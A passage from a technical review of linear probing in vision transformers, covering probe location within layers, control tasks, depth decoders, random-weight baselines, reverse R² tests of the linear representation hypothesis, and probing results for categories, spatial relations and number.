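*Perception Encoder* found its best vectors in the intermediate layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors within each layer as well as comparing layers. It used eight vectors per layer: the outputs of the two normalisations, the attention output, the outputs of the three feedforward steps (expansion, non-linear function, compression) and the residual stream after each of its two additions. The researchers averaged each vector over the patch tokens, leaving out the CLS and register tokens, and trained a logistic regression on the average. Their 15 encoders were supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, a family that learns by generating image patches and text in sequence. The study took nearly 90,000 probes, covering 18 classification datasets and some extra tests on corrupted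 images.

The feedforward activation, the expanded vector just after the non-linear function, was the best vector in 64.8 per cent of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset. The output of the second normalisation came next, at 9.3 per cent, and the residual stream at the end of a layer was best in only 5.9 per cent. The best location scored up to about 10 points higher than the final residual stream. DINOv2-L rose from 59.6 to 68.0 per cent on Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings, but had almost no room to improve on a dataset of flowers, where it already scored 99.6 per cent.

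These gains are somewhat overstated because Odonnat and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best location. They present the result as an upper bound on what choosing a location could achieve. ViT-Base has 96 locations to choose from, and the largest DINO models have 320. The texture test set has 1,880 images, so a score near 80 per cent has a sampling error of about 0.9 points. The highest of 96 scores would therefore probably beat the baseline even if all the locations were equally good.

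Always reading the activation in the last layer mostly avoids this problem. This fixed rule beat reading the final residual stream in 63.7 per cent of combinations and recovered 41.9 per cent of the possible gain on average. Searching for the best layer recovered 31.9 per cent when probing the residual stream and 78.1 per cent when probing the activation. For ViT-Base, however, the fixed rule lowered average accuracy from 61.8 to 55.2 per cent, although activations from earlier layers often worked well.

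The case for intermediate layers is strongest for unfamiliar images. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer was earlier when the corruption was worse. Perception Encoder's results are only loosely consistent with this because the training and tasks differed. That encoder learned by matching images with text, which none of the 15 encoders did. Its inner layers also proved useful for detection, tracking and depth estimation, while Odonnat and colleagues tested only classification. Both studies suggest that the final output is often not the best source of features, but they give no common rule for which layer to use instead.

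### Is the activation better or only wider?

In ViT-Large, the residual stream has 1,024 entries per token and the activation has 4,096. More entries give a linear probe more weights to fit, so Odonnat and colleagues checked whether width explains the gain. They compared the activation with the expanded vector just before the non-linear function, which has the same width. These are the average accuracies over the 18 datasets, all from the last layer of the 307-million-parameter models:

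| Encoder | Residual stream | Expanded, before non-linear function | Expanded, after non-linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

They conclude that the larger dimension alone cannot explain the gains. That is true, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expanded vector before the non-linear function is a linear map of the normalised vector that enters the feedforward module. Anything a linear probe can compute from the expanded vector, a linear probe could also compute from the normalised vector, even after averaging over patches. The additional 3,072 entries therefore did not expand the set of functions the probe could compute, and were unlikely to help.

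The non-linear function makes the width useful. The activation vector consists of thousands of hidden units like the one that made the XOR example linearly readable, computed for each patch before averaging. A better control would multiply the same input by a random matrix of the same size, apply the same non-linear function and probe the result. If this random expansion gave similar gains, they would be due to having many non-linear features of any kind; otherwise, the original gains would be due to the features the encoder had learned. Odonnat and colleagues don't report such a test.

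The results from Odonnat and colleagues also show how much the training of the probe matters. Linear probes on the vectors before and after expansion can compute exactly the same functions, unless the expansion matrix discards some directions. Yet the vector before expansion was the best location in 9.3 per cent of combinations, and the vector after it in 0.4 per cent. The difference must come from how the probes were fitted. The study used the same penalty on large weights at every location, and that penalty affects a probe on the 1,024 entries before expansion differently from a probe on the 4,096 entries after it.

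*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares linear probes on a pretrained DINOv3 and on an untrained copy with random weights. Choosing the regularization penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it raised the probe's $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.91 on the pretrained model and from 0.33 to 0.66 on the untrained one. The apparent benefit of pretraining therefore shrank from 0.55 to 0.25, although neither encoder had changed.

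### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

A more flexible probe usually scores higher, but the score alone doesn't show whether the probe found more information in the representation or learned more of the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation. The paper studies language models, where a common test is to predict each word's part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could pass this test by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

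A control task measures how good the probe is at such memorising. The researcher assigns every distinct word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model cannot have learned them, so any success on new sentences comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

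$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, and would be worse evidence about the model than one that scores 95 and 70 per cent. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes matched the accuracy of small neural networks at predicting parts of speech and were more selective, but the neural networks were more accurate on the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words. Some changes to the design of the neural networks made them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, often didn't.

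Selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48 per cent on the control task, which would have made it the least selective in the study, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Each word has a fixed, randomly assigned label, so a representation that makes the word easy to identify also makes the control task easier.

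Photographs do not recur the way words do, so a control task for images has to target a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides an example to follow, although it also studies language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. This preserves any advantage a probe could gain from position, so only a score above the control's is evidence that the probe detects something more. All 50 probes in the main analysis passed.

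A probe that predicts depth from patch tokens can use a very similar shortcut based on patch position, because the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows nearby floor. Shuffling the true depths among photographs, separately for each patch position, would show how much of the probe's score this shortcut explains.

### Three decoders for depth

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared three probes of different capacity in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*. They used NYU Depth V2, a dataset of indoor scenes with measured depths. Each probe predicted depth using features from four layers of a frozen ViT-Large encoder: DINOv2, MAE or iBOT (which combines self-distillation with masked prediction). The linear probe maps each patch token to 256 depth ranges. The MLP adds a non-linear hidden layer but still processes each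 patch separately, while DPT combines information from all the patches. The score is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Encoder | Linear | MLP per patch | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT-L | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE-L | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain from replacing a linear probe with an MLP to information entangled within a patch, and the further gain from replacing the MLP with a DPT probe to information scattered across patches. Because MAE gains 0.063 from the second change and DINOv2 only 0.016, they infer that geometric information is spread across many patches in MAE but aligned for linear extraction in DINOv2.

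A linear probe on DINOv2 beats the strongest decoder on MAE by a wide margin, which strongly supports the second half of that inference. The first half depends on how improvement is measured, because DINOv2 had little room left to improve. Switching from the MLP to DPT removes about 23 per cent of the remaining errors for DINOv2 and 18 per cent for MAE, so on this measure the order reverses and DINOv2 improves more.

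It's also unclear whether a gain from DPT reveals scattered depth information. A patch of blank white wall could be one metre away or five, and only the rest of the room shows which. A per-patch probe can estimate that patch's depth only if the encoder's attention has already brought in the context. DPT can gather the context itself and learn from the training set how rooms are usually laid out. Its advantage on MAE may mean that MAE's tokens hold the visual evidence for depth and that DPT infers depth from it.

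A decoder's score can only be a lower bound on the geometry in the features, although Zhou and colleagues describe DPT as the upper bound. MAE's good reconstructions in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues give some reason to expect that another decoder could score above 0.702. For example, a decoder that rebuilt the photograph and then ran a dedicated depth network on it might do much better than DPT.

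### Taking the probe's weights apart

The same study then asks how many directions in the representation the linear probe relies on. Its weight matrix $W$ has one row for each of the 256 depth ranges and one column for each of the 4,096 feature entries. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simple parts, so that the probe's output for a feature vector $z$ becomes

$$Wz=\sum_{m}\sigma_m\,u_m\,(v_m^{\top}z)$$

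Each $v_m$ is a direction in the representation, $v_m^{\top}z$ is how far $z$ extends along it, $u_m$ is the pattern of depth scores it produces, and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the effect. The directions are sorted from largest $\sigma_m$ to smallest. Zhou and colleagues kept only the part of $z$ that lies along the first $k$ directions and passed it to the same probe without retraining it. With 32 directions, MAE recovered more than 98 per cent of its full linear score. DINOv2 needed 64 or more, which they attribute to the finer detail that is linearly accessible in its representation.

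This is good evidence that a few dozen directions are enough for the depth that a linear probe can read. That number may depend as much on the task as on the encoders. Depth is one number per location, so if the probe had predicted it directly with a single output, $W$ would have had one row and one direction would have been enough for any encoder. Splitting depth into 256 ranges raises the number of directions needed, because a probe has to combine several to favour a range in the middle.

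As a control, they removed the first $k$ directions and gave the probe what was left. The score collapsed to below 0.18, and they conclude that the linearly decodable geometry is largely confined to the first $k$ directions. But the collapse follows from the construction. With those directions gone, the output of the frozen probe is

$$\sum_{m>k}\sigma_m\,u_m\,(v_m^{\top}z)$$

which contains only the parts with the weakest effect. Once $k$ reaches the number of directions the probe uses, the sum is empty, and the probe gives the same answer for every image whatever the rest of the representation contains.

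Suppose a representation has two entries, the exact depth and the depth plus a small random error. The best linear probe uses only the first entry. Removing that entry makes the probe useless, but a new probe trained on the second would recover the depth almost perfectly. Only a probe retrained on the residual could show that depth is no longer linearly readable there. The other control, in which the probe receives the features along $k$ random directions, has a similar flaw. With 32 random directions out of 4,096, less than 1 per cent of each direction the probe relies on survives on average, so a frozen probe would fail even if depth information were spread throughout the representation.

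Zhou and colleagues' layer-by-layer result is more reliable because they trained a new probe at each layer. In the 24-layer DINOv2, the direction that surfaces face was easiest to read at layer 18, depth at layer 21 and object categories at layer 24. They interpret this as a shift from geometry to meaning. The last layers may still hold the geometric information in a different format, but it is harder to recover for anyone who reads only the final layer. In MAE and iBOT, surface direction also peaked early, but the peaks for depth and categories were not clearly separated, so the full sequence may be specific to DINOv2.

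## Whether a successful linear probe shows a linear representation

Zhou and colleagues used the accuracy of a linear probe to make claims about how an encoder organises geometry. Many papers do the same, often citing the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions, several of which add up to form a representation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The strong version of the hypothesis says that networks represent all the features they use as directions, and it has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, which says that networks represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover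 the feature that failed.

"Linear" can mean several things here. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes linear separability from a shared direction. The number of cups is linearly separable if a linear classifier can tell images of two cups from images of three, which is all a linear probe tests. It has a shared direction if adding the third cup, with everything else unchanged, moves the vector in the same direction in every image. A stricter condition, additivity, also requires the vector to move the same distance.

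### The usual inference

Spelled out, the argument from a probe to a linear representation goes like this:

1. A linear probe on the frozen representation predicts a property accurately on new images.
2. The probe's weights define a direction, and an image's position along that direction tracks the property.
3. Training produced this direction.
4. The direction is one of the main axes along which the encoder arranges images.

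The weights of an accurate linear probe give a direction in the representation that predicts the label. Claims that training produced this direction, or that it is one of the representation's main axes, need separate evidence and often lack it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a paper on language models, lists linear probing among the empirical evidence for the linear representation hypothesis.

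Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, is more careful than most but still concludes too much. Linear probes on a ViT-Base trained for classification predicted the depth of each patch slightly better than small neural networks did, and Sanghavi infers that depth "occupies a clean linear subspace". But these networks have one hidden layer and can closely approximate a linear probe, so their worse scores on new images mainly show that they overfitted. Sanghavi also removed the probe's direction from every token, which raised the error by up to 165 per cent, while removing random directions usually changed it very little. This test has the same flaw as Zhou and colleagues' removal test, because a frozen probe is bound to fail without the direction it uses.

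### Why a random network can pass

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt object in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a wide enough network with random weights can also give an accurate linear readout.

The XOR example shows how. No linear probe can read $a$ XOR $b$ from $a$ and $b$ alone. Now add one hidden unit with arbitrary weights, say $\varphi=\max(0,\;0.7a+0.4b-0.5)$. It outputs 0.2 for $a=1,b=0$, 0.6 for $a=b=1$, and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then compute the label exactly, because

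$$a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b = 2a+b-5\varphi$$

The unit helps with XOR without having been trained to, because most weights that make its output bend somewhere between the four inputs would have worked.

For images, the argument needs many random features. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a feature of image $x$ computed with random weights $\omega$. We can write many properties $z(x)$ as a weighted average over all such features, and approximate that average with a sample of $d$ of them:

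$$z(x)=\mathbb E_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on $d$ random features. Its expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, so doubling the width halves the bound. Here $K$ is the largest value a feature can take, and $R$ measures how complicated the property is for features of this kind.

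The theorem guarantees only that good weights exist. Training still has to find them from a limited number of labelled images, and for a property like dog breed, $R$ could be so large that 768 features are far too few. How well random networks do at realistic sizes therefore has to be measured, and the results vary. In Sanghavi's study, the best linear probe had an average depth error of 0.875 metres on the trained network and about 1.07 metres on the same architecture with random weights. Much of the untrained network's success probably comes from the shortcut based on patch position. For detecting object boundaries, average precision was 0.83 with trained weights and 0.60 with random ones, while random guessing would score about 0.34. In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), random features were close to useless. Replacing a pretrained CLIP encoder with a frozen random one lowered the accuracy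 of the recurrent network trained on top of it from 0.771 to 0.596.

Researchers who claim that training made a property linearly accessible should compare their probe's performance with that of the same kind of probe on a random-weight encoder. Better performance on the trained encoder still doesn't show that the property is a main axis of the representation.

### What a linear world model requires

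Kutluozen and colleagues define the picture that the usual inference has in mind. Let $f(x)$ be the representation and $\tilde z(x)$ the properties of interest, rescaled so that each has variance 1 and none correlates with another. The encoder is a linear world model of these properties if

$$f(x)=W\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),\qquad \mathbb E\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2\|W\|_F^2$$

with a small $\sigma^2$ and a remainder $\varepsilon$ that doesn't correlate with the properties. The term $\|W\|_F^2$ is the variance that the properties account for linearly, so $\sigma^2$ limits how much other variance there can be relative to it. In this sense, "world model" means only that a stated list of properties dominates the representation.

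One test is to run the probe backwards. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, had tried this in neuroscience. Artificial networks that predicted responses in the visual cortex of macaques well often contained units that the macaque responses could not predict. Kutluozen and colleagues predict the representation from the properties and measure the share of its variance they explain:

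$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\|f(x)-W_{\mathrm{rev}}z(x)-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb E\|f(x)-\mathbb E f\|^2}$$

This reverse $R^2$ has a ceiling below 1. A linear prediction from $r$ independent properties can vary in at most $r$ directions, and no $r$ directions hold more variance than the leading principal components, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along these components, then

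$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}\le C_r=\frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Dividing the reverse $R^2$ by $C_r$ gives the share of the attainable variance that the properties actually take.

Spectral concentration measures how closely the properties line up with the leading components, regardless of how much variance each component holds. It is the reverse $R^2$ computed after rescaling the first $r$ components to equal variance. The last test is whether a probe trained on one kind of image transfers to another.

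Suppose a representation has ten dimensions. The value along one direction equals the property exactly and has variance 1. The values along the other nine are unrelated to the property and have variance 11 each. The total variance is $1+9\times11=100$.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's $R^2$ | the probe reads the first direction | 1 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 1/100 | 0.01 |
| Ceiling | 11/100 | 0.11 |
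| Share of the attainable variance | 1/11 | 9% |
| Spectral concentration | the leading component is unrelated | 0 |

The probe is perfect, yet the property is the smallest thing going on in the representation. In Kutluozen and colleagues' terms, $\sigma^2$ is 99.

Multiplying the first direction by 10 raises its variance to 100 out of 199 and the reverse $R^2$ to about 0.50. The property then explains all of the attainable variance. But dividing the probe's weight on that direction by 10 gives exactly the same predictions, so the linearly usable information hasn't changed. Whether the rescaling matters depends on what one means by the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If the original and rescaled representations count as the same,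 reverse $R^2$ is not a useful measure, because it differs between them.

Scale does matter when training penalizes large weights. In a simulation with two properties, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a small network together with a linear readout. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one, though the readout was perfect both times. Readout from a random network was also nearly perfect once the network had about 100 units, but the reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2.

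### Results on SVG-World

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. Each layout appears in two styles, an underwater scene with a dolphin and a turtle, and a western scene with two horses. Each style has 10,000 images. The probes predict the two position coordinates of each person and animal, 12 numbers in total.

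On the CLS token of DINOv3-B/16, the base-sized model, the probe's average $R^2$ was 0.88. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. In the underwater style, the positions explained about a third of the attainable variance (0.21 out of 0.61). The trained encoder is therefore far from both a random encoder and a linear world model. Since the program computes every image from 20 numbers, the rest of the variance must reflect the remaining eight (skin colours and the directions people face) or non-linear functions of the 20.

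The probe's advantage over a probe on a random network is less certain, because tuning the penalty on large probe weights raised the random network's score from 0.33 to 0.66. The random network's features have 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them and a fixed penalty limits it more.

The next table gives results with tuned penalties, averaged over both styles. Each cell shows the trained encoder and then its random counterpart.

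| Encoder | Probe's $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of attainable variance | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 38% / 4% | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 31% / 4% | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 26% / 5% | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 35% / 5% | 0.34 / 0.07 |
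| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 27% / 4% | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 55% / 49% | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The probe decodes positions better from the trained large DINOv3 than from the trained small one, but positions account for less of the large model's variance. That makes sense for a general-purpose encoder, which has many other things to represent. For the random versions, the probe's $R^2$ rises from 0.45 to 0.74 as the vectors widen from 384 to 1,024 entries. This fits the theorem, though the large model also has more layers. If the trend continued, $R^2$ would become less and less informative about what training had done.

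For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the untrained version scores higher than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave this network out of their totals because they did not calibrate the untrained version's normalisation layers. But a linear probe on the raw pixels of SVG-World images, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached an $R^2$ of 0.995, higher than on any of the encoders. Each person and animal moves within its own fixed lane, which probably makes its position easy to read from particular pixels. The usual inference from probe success to linear representation would imply that the pixels are a better linear representation of position than DINOv3.

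Pixels also reached 42 per cent of their attainable variance, more than DINOv3-B/16 did. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their tests can rule out a linear world model but cannot establish one. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of single objects against plain backgrounds, the trained and random versions of DINOv3-B/16 had the same probe $R^2$ of 0.96, but the random version had a much higher reverse $R^2$, at 0.67 compared with 0.11. A random network that stays close to its input can score well whenever the listed properties account for most of the differences between pixels. Changing how the properties were turned into numbers also reversed the comparison between trained and random weights in two of six combinations of encoder and dataset.

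The results on photographs are closer to those on SVG-World. For 20,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the attributes accounted for 28 to 36 per cent of the attainable variance in trained DINOv3 and CLIP encoders, and 7 to 11 per cent in random ones.

### Whether the same direction works elsewhere

Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer between drawing styles their strongest evidence that training does more than supply rich features. They averaged the patch tokens of DINOv3-B/16, trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. With random weights it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between trained and random weights was about the same across styles (0.42) as within one (0.40). This is good evidence for DINOv3 but not for every encoder,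 because random CLIP weights transferred almost as well as trained ones, as the table shows. Even for DINOv3, the drop to 0.65 means that much of what the probe relied on was specific to the style.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested transfer between images that have much less in common. They studied 46 encoders and ten kinds of change, including the change from two to three in images of handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each type of image, they paired each image showing two with a similar image showing three and subtracted one image's vector from the other's. They then measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average of the other differences. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

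Across all ten kinds of change, the similarity was above a random baseline in 99.1 per cent of tests within one type of image. This baseline is easy to beat, because some alignment is expected whenever the average vectors for a two and a three differ. When the average direction came from one type and the differences from another, the similarity was above the baseline in only 52.2 per cent of tests. The rate was 99.3 per cent for the change from dog to horse and 94.6 per cent for the change from young to old, probably because the visual cues carry over between types. Wrinkles, for example, look similar on faces and hands, but three fingers look nothing like a written 3.

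For the change from two to three, a supervised ViT failed 8 of the 12 tests across types, and a CLIP model passed all 12. But CLIP's similarities across types were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within types. Noise in the individual differences lowers all these numbers, but the directions for different types of image are far from parallel even after allowing for it. An encoder can therefore pass the statistical test for a shared direction and still encode "three" largely separately for fingers and for digits.

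A probe trained on all four types at once could easily hide this. If each type has its own direction for the change from two to three, and these directions are perpendicular, the probe can learn their sum. This one direction gives the correct number for every type, even though the encoder has no single direction that stands for "three".

### When the evidence misleads in the other direction

Reverse $R^2$ and spectral concentration both measure variance, but a property can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one requiring a linear function and the other a highly non-linear one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but the answer to the linear question accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer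 before the output, and the answer to the non-linear question for only about 5 per cent.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures underrate properties that are rarely present or lie on low-variance directions. The measures also give low scores to faithful but curved encodings. Hue, for example, runs from red through the other colours and back to red, so an encoder could place hues around a circle. Neither a straight axis nor a linear probe for the hue value could fit the jump where the scale starts again. Another alternative to directions is a Minkowski sum, in which a representation is the sum of points from several regions.

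The opposite failure is also possible, in which an encoding is linear but a linear probe cannot read it. Suppose that every image shows a dog, a fox or a cat, equally often, and that the encoder represents them as

$$\text{dog}=(1,0),\qquad \text{fox}=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad \text{cat}=(0,1)$$

Each animal has its own direction, and the vector identifies the animal with certainty. But the fox lies halfway between the dog and the cat, so any linear score for the fox is the average of their scores and cannot exceed both. A linear probe for "fox" has an $R^2$ of 0. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two entries gives ¼ for the fox and 0 for the others.

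This problem arises under superposition, when an encoder stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the problem for a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. Non-linear methods could recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, while a linear probe would need about 20,000. These figures come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to 1, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful. A ViT-Large has 1,024 dimensions per token, which is above the lower figure and far below the higher one. If vision encoders store concepts this densely, linear probes will miss many concepts that the encoders represent as directions.

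## What probing finds in the encoders: categories, geometry, number and written text

The accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet leaves little doubt that encoders separate dogs from sofas, but it doesn't show how they arrange the categories relative to one another. Most people would put a dog closer to a fish than to a brown sofa, because dogs and fish are both animals. A linear probe can separate all three whether or not the encoder places them that way.

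### Categories and human similarity judgments

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders with people on an odd-one-out task. People see three images and pick the one that fits least. An encoder's pick is the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar vectors, so the task needs no trained probe. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The researchers collected a new set of human judgments, called Levels, with three kinds of trial. Coarse trials use images from broadly different categories, fine trials use images from within one category, and class-boundary trials test where one category ends and another begins.

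| Trials | Lowest encoder | Highest encoder | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% (supervised ViT-B) | 57.4% (DINOv2) | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% (supervised ViT-B) | 62.9% (the original DINO) | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% (CapPa, trained to write captions) | 93.7% (supervised ViT-L) | 89.2% |

An encoder can score higher than people agree with each other, because its answer only has to match the majority's.

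The supervised ViT-L does best at class boundaries, which its training rewards, while the supervised ViT-B scores barely above chance on coarse trials. The ViT-B places lizards close to some plants and fruits that share their texture, colour or background, so similarity between raw vectors can reflect surface cues at the coarse level. DINOv2 comes much closer to human judgments, although it was trained without labels or captions.

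An encoder with a low coarse score may still contain the information that a lizard is an animal. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted an affine map (a matrix and an offset) to one pretrained encoder's representations to make their similarities match human ones. With this map, the encoder reached 61.7 per cent on test trials from THINGS, an older odd-one-out dataset where disagreement between people sets a ceiling of 66.7 per cent. Most of the information needed to predict human judgments was therefore linearly accessible in that encoder.

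They then fine-tuned other encoders to imitate this one, which raised the coarse scores to between 65.7 and 68.6 per cent. These scores are weaker evidence about the original encoders, because fine-tuning changed their weights and may have added structure that wasn't there. The new arrangement seems useful, though, because linear probes on the fine-tuned encoders did better on the BREEDS benchmarks, where training and test images come from different subgroups of the same category.

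*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found that encoders generally agreed less with human judgments on coarse similarity, using three datasets that included THINGS and Levels. Agreement also depends on the layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that vision transformers trained on pairs of images and text matched people best in their middle layers, while convolutional networks did so in the final layer. A comparison that uses only the output could therefore underrate some transformers.

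### Depth, viewpoint and spatial relations

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani et al., 2024) found that the encoders of the time supported good estimates of depth and surface direction from a single photograph, but that their features were much less consistent across views of the same scene. These results are compatible because a probe can estimate depth from cues within one photograph, such as the position of the floor, even if the encoder gives a chair leg different vectors from the front and from the side.

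Later probes, such as those of Zhou and colleagues on DINOv2, support the single-view result. Fewer results address viewpoint. Mason and colleagues showed in 2026 that DINOv3's representations distinguish rotated text from mirrored text, which takes more than identifying the letters. But text is flat, so this is only indirect evidence about how the features of a solid object change as a camera moves around it.

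Spatial relations are easier to isolate with artificial images that contain no objects or scenes from which a model could guess the relation. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) drew a cloud of 30 to 60 blue dots and a red copy that they shifted, scaled or rotated. They trained a linear probe on every layer of five frozen encoders to classify the direction of the change, such as left or right, and reported the best layer. DINOv2-large and SigLIP-large both peaked at 85.4 per cent, at layers 16 and 11 respectively. Probes for the size of the change reached an $R^2$ of 0.86 and 0.89.

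Gazak and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is present whatever the training objective. However, the 85 per cent is an average, and accuracy varied widely between transformations. Across the five encoders, the probes scored 97 to 100 per cent on shifts and scaling but only 57 to 78 per cent on rotation, where guessing between clockwise and counterclockwise would score 50 per cent.

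The geometry of the task may explain part of this gap. Write $b_i$ for the position of a blue dot and $r_i$ for that of its red partner, both measured from the centre of the image. The following sums reveal the three kinds of change:

$$\text{shift: }\sum_i (r_i-b_i)\qquad \text{scale: }\sum_i\big(\|r_i\|-\|b_i\|\big)\qquad \text{rotation: }\sum_i\big(b_i^{x}r_i^{y}-b_i^{y}r_i^{x}\big)$$

The sums for shift and scale are each a total over the red dots minus a total over the blue dots. An encoder could compute each total without pairing the dots, and a linear probe could then subtract one from the other. The sum for rotation multiplies the coordinates of each blue dot by those of its partner. As with the XOR example, a linear probe can't do this multiplication, so the encoder must have already compared the partners.

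High scores on shifts may therefore be weak evidence of what the encoder learned in training, especially since coloured dots on a plain grey background are even simpler than the SVG-World scenes, where raw pixels were enough for a linear probe. Probing an encoder with random weights would test this. The scores on rotation are lower but more informative, because rotation is harder to recover from the dots' positions alone. Gazak and colleagues also caution that results on dots don't extend to natural images.

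### Number

Sonthalia and colleagues found that different kinds of image shared a direction for the change from two to three in 46.9 per cent of tests across all 46 encoders. Of the ten changes they tested, only cooked to raw (44.7 per cent) and dry to wet (18.3 per cent) had lower rates.

The table gives their results for individual encoders and shows which kinds of image share a direction. The values are cosine similarities between the direction estimated from one kind of image and the changes in another. A dash means no comparison was distinguishable from the baseline.

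| Encoder | Within one kind | Dots and spheres | Written digits and any other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.05 in one direction only | 0.03 in one of six comparisons |
| MAE | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.34 | – |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.11 to 0.12 | – |
| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.49 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.39 |

MAE has a stronger link between dots and spheres than CLIP does. The link is more likely to reflect visual similarity than an abstract concept of number, which we would not expect to be stronger in MAE. A third dot and a third sphere both add another round shape and cover more of the background, and MAE's training on pixels would encourage it to encode those changes. Visual similarity would also explain why MAE has no detectable link between dots and fingers.

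The link between digits and objects is harder to explain by surface cues, because a written 3 has no more parts than a written 2. Of these five encoders, only CLIP and SigLIP, the two trained with captions, link digits to all the other kinds of image. Captions are a plausible source of the link, since a picture of the digit 3 and a picture of three dogs may both come with the word "three". But CLIP and SigLIP were also trained on different images from the other encoders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions.

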